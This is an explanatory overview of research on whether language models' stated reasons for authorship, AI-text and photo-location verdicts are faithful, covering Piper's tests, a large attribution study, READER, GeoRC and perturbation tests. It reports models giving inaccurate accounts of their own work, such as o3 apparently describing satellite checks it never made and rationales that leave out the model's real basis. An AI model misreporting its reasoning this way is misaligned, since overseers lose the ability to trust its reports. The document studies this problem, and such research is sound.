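# Using tasks with hidden ground truth to test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful

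## Stated reasons, real reasons and tasks with hidden deciding features

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their answers, but the explanation is also generated text. Nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer, and readers usually can't check. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes that computation. One way to test for faithfulness is to use tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer but people can't easily see which features reveal it. The main example is identifying the author of an anonymous text.

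The journalist Kelsey Piper ran an informal version of such a test in April 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. As she reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she pasted in 125 words of an unpublished draft about watching another country's political television, and Claude named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had switched off memory and was using incognito mode, and she got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, which bypasses the chat app. Claude also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review (she has never published one), about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she wrote 15 years ago.

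The models' reasons for these guesses were much worse than the guesses themselves, and Piper writes that the reasons were often "absolute nonsense". Claude argued that the film review pointed to her because effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, a claim Piper doubts. ChatGPT said the college essay was clearly by someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas. Piper thinks the models pick up imperceptible tics in prose and then make up a detective story about them.

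That may well be right, but her test can't establish it. The justifications were bad evidence, but a model can rely on bad evidence, including a false belief about what effective altruists watch. A reader commenting under the article suggested that Opus 4.7's training data may have included Piper playing this same game, which would make her a good guess whenever anyone asks the question. If so, none of the explanations included the real reason.

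### What "faithful" means

A model's *verdict* is the answer it gives in the task, such as the name of an author. Its *rationale* consists of the reasons it states for that answer, before or after giving it. The *basis* is whatever features and computation actually produced the verdict. A rationale is *faithful* if it correctly describes the basis, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader.

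The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers in natural language processing often conflated the two. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that people like, but these won't necessarily reflect how the decision was made. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system's help, even though the highlights would contain no information about how it decided.

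They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human opinion, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation wouldn't need one. They also expect every explanation to fail a strict test, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task or kind of input instead. A rationale that names the two features that most influenced the output and omits twenty minor ones is faithful enough for most purposes.

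People also misreport the causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 52 passersby pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The passersby chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody gave position as a reason. In several similar studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, which suggests that both groups relied on shared ideas of what ought to matter.

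### What a known answer adds

Common ideas of what ought to matter spoil most tests of a model's rationale. Suppose a film review calls the film dull and overlong, and a model classifies the review as negative, citing the word "dull". The text the model learned from is full of people giving this sort of reason, so the model could write the same rationale even if it had based its verdict on the one-star rating at the bottom of the page. A sensible rationale is therefore very weak evidence of what the model based its verdict on, because the rationale would probably have been just as sensible whatever the model did.

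Recitation is harder in a *hidden-basis task*, where the correct label is on record but the features that decide it are not evident to people. The tasks that matter most here involve *source attribution*, which means deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a text, or which particular AI model or person wrote it.

The label is useful even though it doesn't reveal the basis for a verdict. A *cue* is any feature of the input that could bear on the verdict, such as a punctuation habit. If a model correctly distinguishes human from AI texts 90% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would get 50%, some informative cue is influencing its verdicts, whatever reasons it gives. The experimenter can also check each cue the model cites. For example, if its rationales keep citing semicolons as the mark of a certain author, the experimenter can count them. If every cited cue proves uninformative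 over many texts while the model still does far better than chance, the rationales are omitting something that mattered, unless the cues are informative only in combination, which is possible but would need to be shown.

The main limit of these tasks is that knowing the correct label does not show how the model reached its answer. An accurate model may cite highly predictive cues but have used entirely different ones. Identifying the cues it used requires separate evidence, from changing the input, examining the model's internal states or controlling its training.

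Using labels this way seems to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg, who also warn against using human-provided right answers in tests of faithfulness, because such answers pull the test towards what people think the model should have done. That is a problem if someone grades a rationale by its resemblance to an expert's, but not if the label serves only to show that the model picked up something informative and to measure how good the cited cues are. A good test would also include the model's mistakes, since a wrong verdict has a basis too.

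Since the 1950s, psychologists have had Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgement, which separates how good the available cues are from how a judge uses them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies it to language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Three questions about a cue need separate answers. In an invented example, a model attributes a newspaper column to a certain writer and cites the spaces around the dashes as its reason.

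| Question | In the example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cue presence | Does the column contain spaced dashes? | Look at the text |
| Cue validity | Do spaced dashes really go with this writer? | Count them in her columns and in other people's |
| Cue use | Does the verdict depend on them? | Close up the spaces, change nothing else, and run the model again |

Perhaps 80 of her last 100 columns have spaced dashes, compared with 30 in 100 by similar writers. The spaced dashes in the text are then valid evidence that she wrote it. If the model still names her after the spaces are removed, it has at least overstated their importance in its rationale, though a model with several good cues can lose one and still reach the same answer from the rest.

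People also use cues that aren't valid. Laubrock cites earlier research in which human readers took first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, which they aren't. Someone who says "I thought a person wrote it because of the childhood anecdote" may be faithfully reporting how they made a bad judgement. The same could be true of Claude and the effective altruists.

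### What makes a good task

The labels have to be certain, or the accuracy figures mean little. The model has to beat chance, since otherwise there may be no informative basis for a rationale to describe. The cues must be non-obvious, or the problem with the film review recurs. The model must not be able to answer from memory. If it has seen a text with its byline, it can simply recall the author, and its remarks about sentence rhythm don't explain its answer. The experimenter must also be able to change one cue in an input without changing the others.

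Laubrock argues that judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text meets most of these conditions. The right answer is on record, and the model reads the whole text before answering, so it doesn't have to recall a fact from memory. Researchers can use simple word statistics to check, independently of the model, whether the text contains information that distinguishes human from AI writing. They can also use texts that no model has seen.

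Information can still leak in from outside the text. One reader who tried to repeat Piper's test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as answers. The reader then noticed that most of Claude's guesses came from a list of writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

The fullest list of controls comes from *Truesight*, a LessWrong forum post that proposes a benchmark called TruesightBench. ("Truesight" is a nickname for a model's ability to infer things about a writer that the text doesn't state.) The benchmark would test each text in several versions. One masks names, organisations, places, web addresses and similar details, another normalises punctuation and capital letters, another shuffles the sentences, and another is paraphrased by a model. If accuracy fell to chance on one version, that would suggest the model was relying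 on what that version removed or changed. One test set would use recruited authors whose writing has never been in training data, and another would use public authors. The difference in accuracy between the two sets would give a rough idea of how much the model relies on memory.

Models may also decline to guess a stranger's identity or background because they were trained to be polite. The proposal is therefore to have the model choose from fixed options, or to measure the probabilities it assigns to them. The baselines would be random guessing, a rule that always picks the most common label, human annotators, and a conventional statistical classifier that uses function-word frequencies, punctuation patterns and sentence lengths.

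All of this is still a proposal. The post's author has done none of the work and doesn't expect to for at least a year. TruesightBench would measure how well models infer things about authors, but it has no step for comparing the outcome with a rationale. It also excludes the open question Piper asked, "who wrote this?" without a list of candidates. The benchmark treats topic and proper names as confounds because it is meant to test inference from style, whereas a faithfulness test can accept an answer based on topic as long as the model says it relied on it.

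### Naming an author, spotting AI text, locating a photograph

If a model is asked to name the author of an unpublished text supplied by its writer, as Piper did, the correct answer is known and the model is unlikely to have memorised the text. Accuracy can be high on such material. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a large attribution study, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, named the reviewer of 55% of some 15,000 confidential conference reviews. It had no list of candidates, so chance accuracy was close to zero.

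However, the task works only for people with enough public writing. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, Claude failed to identify them, though for one passage it guessed two of the writer's close friends, who were in the same online chat group. Piper takes this as a sign that people pick up verbal habits from their friends, but shared topics might explain it just as well. Topic is the task's weak point, because it is an obvious cue that is hard to remove. Piper concedes that her television draft was plainly the start of a political column, which rules out many possible authors, and that her college essay mentioned policy debate.

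When the task is to tell AI text from human text, experimenters can be certain of the AI labels because they can generate those texts themselves, but it is harder to be sure that a text is human. Laubrock used short chat messages that students wrote for the study and never published, but could not determine whether some of the students had used AI to write them. A second source was articles from a local newspaper that apparently never existed in digital form. Most people miss the cues and perform close to chance, but readers who often use language models for their own writing seem to detect AI text reliably. Researchers have also published descriptions of AI style, so a model may by now be able to repeat plausible reasons it learned from them.

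Whether models beat chance at detecting AI-written text depends heavily on the model and the text. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the messages, each labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Desai and colleagues found that newer models match purpose-built detectors on longer and more varied documents. An experimenter therefore has to measure accuracy on the texts used in the experiment before drawing conclusions from the models' stated reasons.

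Locating photographs is the task with the best labels, because where a photograph was taken is a matter of record. It became a popular test in April 2025, when Piper found that OpenAI's model o3 could identify the location of a nondescript beach from a photograph. Scott Alexander followed up with *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), named after a game in which players guess the location of a street scene. Apart from one street-view image, Alexander used personal photographs that were not online, took screenshots of them to remove the metadata and flipped them left to right. From a picture of rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, o3 correctly identified a spot near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It failed to locate a patch of lawn, and it guessed that Alexander's old house, which is in Michigan, was in Minnesota. Alexander found o3's explanations weak even when its answers were right. For Piper's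 beach, for example, it had cited the hue and grain size of the sand.

A larger test had weaker safeguards against memorisation. Sean Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) used 200 public images and found a median error of 83 km for o3, compared with 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. Goedecke also tried a long prompt that Piper had built by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided it. With this prompt, o3's median error rose to 102 km. That is some reason to doubt o3's accounts of its mistakes, though a model might diagnose an error correctly and still be unable to act on the diagnosis.

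Photographs are a problem here because their cues are not very hidden. Expert players know which countries have which bollards, utility poles and soils, and they have written a lot of it down. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 such explanations from three top players and scored models from 2024 and 2025 out of 100 on how closely their reasons agreed with the experts'. The experts agreed with one another at about 57, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. A language model that knew the country and city but never saw the picture scored 18. Llama 3.2, which did see the pictures, scored only 24, although it named the right country 58% of the time. So a system can earn some of the score just by reciting what such a place ought to look like.

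GeoRC measures agreement with experts, so a model that relied on the colour of the sky and accurately reported this would score badly. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark and calls the result "reasoning faithfulness", the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg warned about six years earlier.

A rationale can be scientifically sound without showing how the model reached its answer. *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* (Corin Wagen, 2025) examines o3's claim that it works out latitude from shadows. The geometry is sound. An object of height H with a shadow of length S gives the sun's elevation, θ = arctan(H/S), and latitude at local noon is roughly 90° − θ + δ, where δ is a seasonal correction of up to 23.4° either way. Wagen tried this on a street scene in Phnom Penh, which is at 11.5° north, and got 22° north, give or take 23°. o3 estimated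 12–15° north. It may have measured the shadows better than Wagen did, or it may have recognised a Cambodian street and added the trigonometry afterwards, and we can't tell which from the rationale. Editing the photo could help distinguish the two, but removing a shadow cleanly is harder than closing up the spaces around a dash. For that reason, and because its cues are so well documented, photo location is a poorer test than the two text tasks.

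### Getting at the basis

Most published tests of faithfulness edit a model's input and check how its output changes. In a toy example from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), a model that can work out 3! = 6 switches its answer to 3 after the user suggests it, and its written reasoning never mentions the suggestion. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. An inconsistency is evidence against a stated rationale, but a model can give consistent outputs while producing its answers and explanations through unrelated internal processes. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to identify what a model's answers are actually based on.

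*Perturbation* means removing, masking or degrading part of an input, such as the dashes cited in a rationale, to see whether the verdict changes. A *counterfactual* test changes one specified feature of an input while keeping the input realistic, and compares the changes that alter the verdict with the reasons given in the rationale. *Probing* trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the model's internal states, which can reveal information that is present there but missing from the model's answer. With a *planted rule*, the experimenter trains a chosen decision rule into a model, so the basis for its verdicts is approximately known and can be compared with the rationale.

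## Observation: the reasons models give when they name a source

The simplest way to study rationales is to collect many of them and compare them with the texts and the right answers, without changing anything. Desai and colleagues set out to measure how well models identify authors, but because they asked for a rationale with every answer, their results are also a large survey of the reasons models give.

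### Three tasks, one form to fill in

In the first task, a model reads a document and judges separately whether the ideas and the prose came from a human or an AI. For example, an essay that a student drafts and a chatbot rewrites has human ideas and AI prose. In the second task, the model is given an AI-written text and names the AI that wrote it and the lab that built that AI. In the third, it names the author of a human-written text. It has no web access, no tools and no list of candidates.

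The prompt always asks the model to list each major feature it notices, say who the feature points to and how strongly (low, medium or high), quote the passage that shows it, and explain the connection. The model must then weigh the evidence and name the decisive factor or factors before giving its verdict. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates, with 93% confidence, as the author of a story that The New Yorker published in September 2026. The decisive factor it named was a combination of theme and style, including sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that open with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. Because the model has to quote passages, a reader can check in seconds whether the features it cites are in the text.

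On the first task, Desai and colleagues ran ten models on 36,427 documents. The best three (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) correctly identified the source of the prose 94–95% of the time and the source of the ideas 89–90% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI. Their accuracy on prose was lowest, at 81–83%, when an AI had rewritten or polished human work, partly because some of those edits changed only a few words. False alarms were very rare. Carbon attributed the prose to an AI in one of 9,687 human-written English documents.

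For the second task, 34 models from 11 labs wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The largest set in the third task was the 15,136 confidential reviews already mentioned, which 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One member of the team had been a programme chair and ran that part alone.

| Model | Right lab: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Right lab: eight other labs | Right person: ICML reviews |
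|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 5.4% |

The first column makes the models look slightly better than they are, because they name the big labs too readily. When Fable 5.2 answers "Anthropic", it is right only 51% of the time, and when it answers "OpenAI", only 39%. The best of these results are still far above chance, which leaves the question of whether the rationales cite the cues the models used.

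### What the models cite

To find out what the models associate with each lab, Desai and colleagues split the rationales into single observations (288,430 before Fable 5.2 was added) and had Opus 5.5 group those that described the same trait. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon describe the three big labs in much the same way. They describe GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and relying on aphorisms. They describe Claude as charitable to opposing views and drily witty, with quiet endings and spaces around its dashes. They describe Gemini as piling up adjectives and clichés, inventing named sources in news articles and mixing curly with straight quotation marks.

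This agreement could mean that the traits are real, or that the models have learned the same folklore about how chatbots write. Nisbett and Wilson's participants and outside observers similarly shared ideas about what influences a choice.

Results on the Kimi models, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, give some reason to think that the detectors' rationales depend on the text and not just on Claude's reputation. Opus 5.5 and Argon attribute about nine in ten texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, and nearly all texts by the newer Kimi K3. If they chose "Claude" first and then listed its well-known traits, their rationales for the two Kimi models should look alike. But they cite Claude's distinctive traits far more often for K3. K3 may well have picked up those traits, since US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained it on data from a Claude model.

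K2 raises another problem for the rationales, though. If dry wit and the other traits led the models to answer "Claude", it is hard to see why they gave that answer for K2's texts, in which they seldom found those traits. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't recognise the writer falls back on a lab it knows. If so, the fallback is a large part of the basis for the answer, and a list of stylistic observations leaves it out.

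They also checked the models' answers against a conventional statistical measure of style, built from the frequencies of 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. The closer a lesser-known model was to Claude relative to GPT on this measure, the more often the detectors answered "Claude" (a rank correlation of 0.85). So the verdicts follow real differences in style. But most of the measure consists of word frequencies that no reader would notice, and a model could be picking up on those while citing wit in its rationale.

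Some evidence suggests that the cited cues are also valid, at least for telling AI text from human text. The models treat hedging as a sign of AI prose, a spelled-out moral as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and earlier research found the same associations. Some of that research may have been in the models' training data, but the study by Rajendhran and colleagues that links specific detail to human ideas could not have been, because it came out in October 2026, after the release of both models whose rationales were compared with it. Desai and colleagues caution that their catalogue describes the cues that models cite, not how reliable those cues are.

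#### Same evidence, different deciding factor

On about 2,850 documents, any two of Opus 5.5, Sol and Argon reached the same verdict at least 96% of the time. An AI judge, whose work two people spot-checked, scored the overlap between each pair's lists of evidence for the same document from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.85–0.92 for ideas and 0.74–0.81 for prose. It was lower for the factors the models called decisive, at 0.54–0.64 for ideas and 0.63–0.68 for prose.

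This is roughly what one would expect if the models can all identify what is in a text but are less able to tell which part of it influenced their answer. It would also happen if they report accurately but work differently. If Opus 5.5 cites a story's stated moral as what revealed the source, and Sol cites the lack of specific detail, both could be right about themselves. Comparing two runs of the same model on the same document would be useful, since a model that names a new decisive factor each time is probably not reporting anything stable. The published comparison only pairs different models.

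Repeated runs on the third task show how easily a model can give reasons for a different name when it judges the same comment again. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same username all five times for only a third of them. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. The prompt asked for quoted evidence and a decisive factor every time.

#### True claims and telling topics

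Invented supporting facts seem to be uncommon in models' rationales for peer reviews, although Piper's examples suggest that models do make them up. Desai and colleagues had Argon pick out claims about the outside world from 20,000 rationales by four models (Fable 5.2 was not among them) and check 5,477 of the claims with Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of those it could assess. There was fewer than one such claim for every two rationales, because most observations describe the review itself or speculate about the reviewer.

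A model can also justify a wrong answer with true claims. DeepSeek made about a quarter of the claims, but it named the right reviewer only 5% of the time. If it also made a quarter of the checked claims, about 84% of its checked claims were supported even if every unsupported claim was DeepSeek's.

What a rationale discusses is a better guide to whether the answer is right. Sol labeled the rationales for 5,000 of the ICML reviews with nine or ten topics each, from a set of 77. Fable 5.2 was more often correct when it cited the review's references to earlier research or its technical reasoning, and more often wrong when it discussed the review's format and layout (a correlation of −0.36). Wrong answers and low confidence were also more common when it called the author "a researcher" or "an anonymous reviewer".

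Someone using these models could usefully treat a rationale about layout as a warning. But the technical reasoning may not have produced the correct answers. A detailed review gives a model more clues to the reviewer's identity and more to write about, so correct names and technical rationales would tend to occur together even if the model had recognised the reviewer by something else.

Desai and colleagues mostly take the rationales at face value. They analyse them "to see which features of the text each model relies on", and write in a caption that Fable 5.2 "bases each decision on concrete evidence". Their paper has no limitations section and doesn't discuss faithfulness. However, their results on who can be identified point to an influence outside the text.

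### What predicts a correct answer

Reviewers sometimes cite their own papers. A self-citation is the kind of cue one would hope to find in a rationale, because it is informative and easy to quote. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of the public reviews that contained one, compared with 17% of those that didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, and those 106 account for only about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers on the public reviews.

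The best general predictor of whether a model would identify an author was its familiarity with that author. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, the rating predicted success better than the account's posting activity did. One model's ratings also predicted another model's successes, presumably because their training data overlapped substantially.

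Extra reasoning helped most on Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed just below 90% at every setting. The extra reasoning looks more like an attempt to recall the writer than a closer analysis of the prose.

In another experiment, Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only each username and the forum, and then tried to name the supposed author of each imitation. Among the accounts it called familiar, it succeeded at least once for 45% of those it had identified from real comments, but for only 4% of those it had failed to identify. So it seems to store something about how certain people write, not just their names, and it can both produce and recognise that style.

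The paper doesn't show whether the rationales mention the model's familiarity with the author. It defines only 13 of the 77 topics for the ICML rationales and 7 of the 45 for Reddit, and none of those 20 is about familiarity. The example rationales in the paper don't mention it either.

Models arguably needn't mention their familiarity with a source if it only makes recognition possible. A literary scholar who recognises a passage of Oates will point to the fragments and the menace without adding "and I have read a lot of Oates", because that is obvious. The omission matters more if familiarity affects which of several candidates the model picks. If a review fits two researchers equally well and the model names the one it has read more of, "the phrasing is characteristic of her" is true but omits why the model chose her over the other researcher. The models' treatment of AI labs suggests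 that this happens. They credit Anthropic and OpenAI with many texts by labs they know less well, and when they get the lab right, they usually name an older model than the one that wrote the text.

Familiarity ratings and confidence figures are self-reports too, and Fable 5.2's confidence figures are also quite good. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. So some models can report some things about themselves accurately, but DeepSeek's average confidence was 43% and its accuracy was 5%. Researchers can check familiarity ratings and confidence figures against the labels, but they have no answer key for the reasons.

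#### Reasons for not answering

The models also gave reasons when they declined to name anyone, and some of these reasons were supported by other evidence. When Fable 5.2 named nobody for a public review, about half of its replies said that an AI had written the review or helped with it. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 93% of those reviews as AI text.

The stated reasons for refusals on Reddit comments are harder to trust. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 comments and prompt through the plain API and through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the tool's own instructions and features removed. The model refused 16 times through the API and 199 times through Claude Code. In nearly all the refusals on both routes, it cited the harm of naming the wrong person.

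That harm is the same whichever route the request takes, so it can't explain why one route produced twelve times as many refusals. Concern about the harm may still have contributed to the refusals, with something about Claude Code making the model more sensitive to it. But nothing in the refusals indicates that the route mattered.

### When the reasons come before the answer

So far, the rationale could be made up after the model has settled on a verdict. The prompt's format is some evidence against this, because the model writes its observations before its verdict. Each word a language model writes can depend on all the text before it, so the observations could influence the verdict.

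Desai and colleagues have some evidence that asking a model for its reasoning can change its answers. They tried several prompts with Sol on about 5,500 documents. One prompt only defined the terms, and the next also asked for structured reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised Sol's accuracy on ideas from 92.0% to 96.6% overall, and from 84.2% to 94.8% on documents where an AI had written up human ideas. Its accuracy on prose hardly changed, going from 88.8% to 88.5%.

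The written reasoning probably contributes something to the verdicts on ideas, since reasons added after the verdict was settled couldn't raise accuracy. But this doesn't show that the factor Sol named as decisive actually determined the verdict. The instruction may only have led Sol to consider the ideas apart from the polished AI wording around them. It also seems to have made Sol more cautious about answering "AI". Sol wrongly attributed human ideas to an AI 3.4% of the time instead of 11.3%, and it missed slightly more of the real AI ideas. Either effect could occur even if the listed reasons were inaccurate. For prose, where the model has to fill in the same kind of list, there is no sign that the list helped.

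A model may also have chosen its answer before it wrote the first observation, even if the observations come first in the visible reply, because these models usually do some hidden reasoning before they write it. DeepSeek was the only model in the authorship task whose hidden reasoning the researchers could read, and they found mostly hedging and indecision.

#### READER: reasons learned from another model

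Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, trained a detector to give its reasons before its verdict. They had GPT-5 label texts as human or AI and explain each label in a few sentences. They kept the 19,684 explanations that followed the required format and came with a correct label, and trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate them. In a second round, they trained it on 77,103 more texts that had labels but no explanations. The finished model, also called READER, labeled 95.3% of a balanced test set correctly. On a sample of the same test set, GPT-5.2 got 66.4% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 73.1%.

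Su and colleagues report that READER's rationales contain interpretable evidence and are "strongly aligned" with its verdicts, and that writing the rationale first improves its accuracy. Rationales can align with verdicts without being faithful. Suppose a second classifier that read only the rationales could always tell whether READER had answered "human" or "AI". This would show that the rationales argue for the verdicts, but not that READER reached the verdicts for the reasons it gave.

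READER's training makes the gap easy to see. For a text x, a rationale c and a correct label y, the first round of training minimises

−log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c).

The first term rewards the model for writing what GPT-5 would write about the text x. The second rewards it for giving the right label after reading both x and the rationale c. Nothing in the formula requires the label to depend on c, so the model could get the label from x alone, write a GPT-5-style case for it, and do equally well on both terms. The filter doesn't prevent this, because it tests whether GPT-5's label was right, not whether GPT-5's explanation accurately described how it reached that label.

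READER learned its reasons from GPT-5, yet its accuracy is almost 29 points higher than that of a later version of GPT-5. It might be applying the same reasons with much better judgement. It might also have learned from the labels to detect patterns that GPT-5's reasons don't cover.

In one example from the paper, the two models read a five-sentence story, written by a person, about a man called Dallas who goes on holiday to Florida. READER answered "human" and cited the very simple sentences, which it described as typical of casual human writing. GPT-5.2 answered "AI" and cited the same feature, saying the sentences read like a template. Each rationale supports its verdict, but the simple sentences can't explain why the answers differ unless the models also differ in some way that neither explains.

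#### What such explanations do for people

Su and colleagues want users to be able to inspect the evidence behind a verdict, and users clearly need this when a verdict could lead to an accusation. In May 2026, for instance, the magazine Granta asked Claude whether an AI had written a prize-winning story, and the story's author was later cleared of misconduct. But reading the model's reasons may not help people judge the verdict.

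In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI-generated explanation on 95 people who were trying to identify authors. One kind described features of the style, much like the rationales above, and the other rewrote passages to illustrate the style. Neither made people more accurate overall. The rewrites helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, but showing both kinds together made them rely on it too much.

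Bao and colleagues measured how explanations affect people, and their result would hold whether or not the explanations were faithful. It does suggest that readers judge rationales poorly in this kind of task, where they can't easily see the relevant features. More explanation persuaded people without informing them, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had feared.

### Asking o3 how it does it

Sometimes a model's own account becomes the accepted explanation of its abilities. One example is the shadow method that o3 is supposed to use for estimating latitude. *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* gives Wagen's best understanding of the method, based, he says, on many conversations with an AI model. When Wagen's own attempt on the Phnom Penh photograph went wrong, he asked o3 to explain the mistake. It replied, among other things, that the season matters less near the equator. Wagen confirmed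 this with a short program, but the program couldn't show whether o3 had used any astronomy to place the photograph.

A simpler explanation is that o3 might talk about shadows because its prompt mentions them. Wagen used Piper's prompt, which *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reproduces in full. The prompt includes instructions to measure a shadow and the object that casts it, and the formula for calculating latitude from them. A model that has just read those instructions will probably describe its work in those terms, whatever it did.

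Shadows are an unlikely source for the Phnom Penh answer in particular, because o3's range was only three degrees wide. The formula depends on the height of the midday sun on the date of the photograph, which changes by about 0.4° a day near an equinox. Even with perfect measurements, o3 would have had to know the date to within about a week to get a three-degree range from shadows, or to within about two months around a solstice. A street in tropical Cambodia gives few clues to the season, though it gives plenty to the country.

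Piper also warns o3 in the prompt that it tends to imagine having checked satellite images when it hasn't. Evidently it had been reporting steps it never took, which is a clear case of an unfaithful rationale. In other cases the stated reasons were merely too thin to explain the answer. o3 placed a photograph of a featureless plain within about 110 miles of the right spot, on the border of Texas and New Mexico, and when Alexander asked how it had known the elevation, it cited the grass and the colour of the sky. If the stated evidence would fit a much larger area and the answer is nearly right, the rationale has probably left something out.

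o3's stated reason held up better on one of Alexander's photographs, a close-up of the Mekong that was little more than a brown rectangle. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth among its guesses, explaining that dams upstream now trap the river's silt, so the water has lately looked more blue-green than brown. The picture was from 2008. When Alexander gave o3 the same photograph in a new conversation and told it the year, it ranked the Mekong first, as it should have if the reason was real. This was a single try, and a second run might have changed the ranking anyway, but it tested whether the answer would change when the reason no longer applied, which can't be tested by reading the explanation.

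### The limits of reading rationales

Desai and colleagues report a contrasting case, in which Opus 5.5 used a date in the text to conclude that the text must be older than language models. This reasoning appeared in 9.5% of its rationales for fully human texts. Anyone can check that the date is there. It is also a sensible cue, since a text that really dates from 2015 is very unlikely to be by a chatbot.

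When the researchers changed every year in a set of dated documents to 2026, hardly any of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed. Old dates had seemed to explain some of the model's mistakes. When it made the same argument from the date about texts in which an AI had rewritten human work, its accuracy on the prose was 35%, compared with about 80% on such texts in general.

Perhaps the texts with old dates were hard to classify for some other reason, such as very light AI editing, and the date was only the easiest detail to quote. Either way, reading the rationales and checking the labels could show that the date was present and how well it predicted the source, but finding out whether the verdict depended on the date required editing the text.

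## Perturbation: removing or altering what the model cites

To test a cue that a rationale cites, an experimenter removes or neutralises it, runs the model again with the same prompt and checks whether the verdict changes. One altered text proves little, so the experimenter repeats this on many texts and counts the changed verdicts.

The number of verdicts that change after an edit needs a baseline, because language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after an edit, and 10 in 100 change when the model is run again on the original text, the edit probably accounts for only about two of the 12.

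The baseline differs a lot between tasks. When Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 twice whether a person or an AI had written the prose of 190 documents, only four verdicts changed. Fable 5.2's guesses at who wrote a Reddit comment changed much more over five runs. But it was right in all five runs on 25% of the comments and wrong in all five on 63%, so only 12% moved between right and wrong. Counting only those moves, and ignoring swaps of one wrong name for another, gives a much steadier baseline. Answers were steadier still for the accounts Fable 5.2 rated most familiar. It was right all five times on 93% of their comments, so if it gets one of those wrong after an edit, the edit is probably responsible.

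### Necessity and sufficiency

A rationale that cites a cue could mean that the verdict would have been different without it, or that the cue alone was enough to produce the verdict. Researchers call these properties necessity and sufficiency. (Necessity also goes by the name comprehensiveness.) Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turn them into scores. For a model M that gives the verdict y on the input x, and a feature f of that input:

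necessity of f = share of runs in which M(x with f changed) ≠ y

sufficiency of f = share of runs in which M(x with only f kept) = y

Pawar and colleagues had eight models match 100 invented clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that most influenced each choice. They measured the necessity of a detail, such as the client's age, by replacing it with a very different value and asking for a recommendation three times. They measured its sufficiency by keeping it and replacing the client's other 17 details with "UNKNOWN". The two scores often ranked the cited details differently, and the rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

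The models' reasons carried some information. For two Claude models, changing the first factor they cited altered the answer about 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the second and 32% for the third. But in 58% of the advisor recommendations, at least one detail the model hadn't cited was more necessary than the least necessary of the three it cited.

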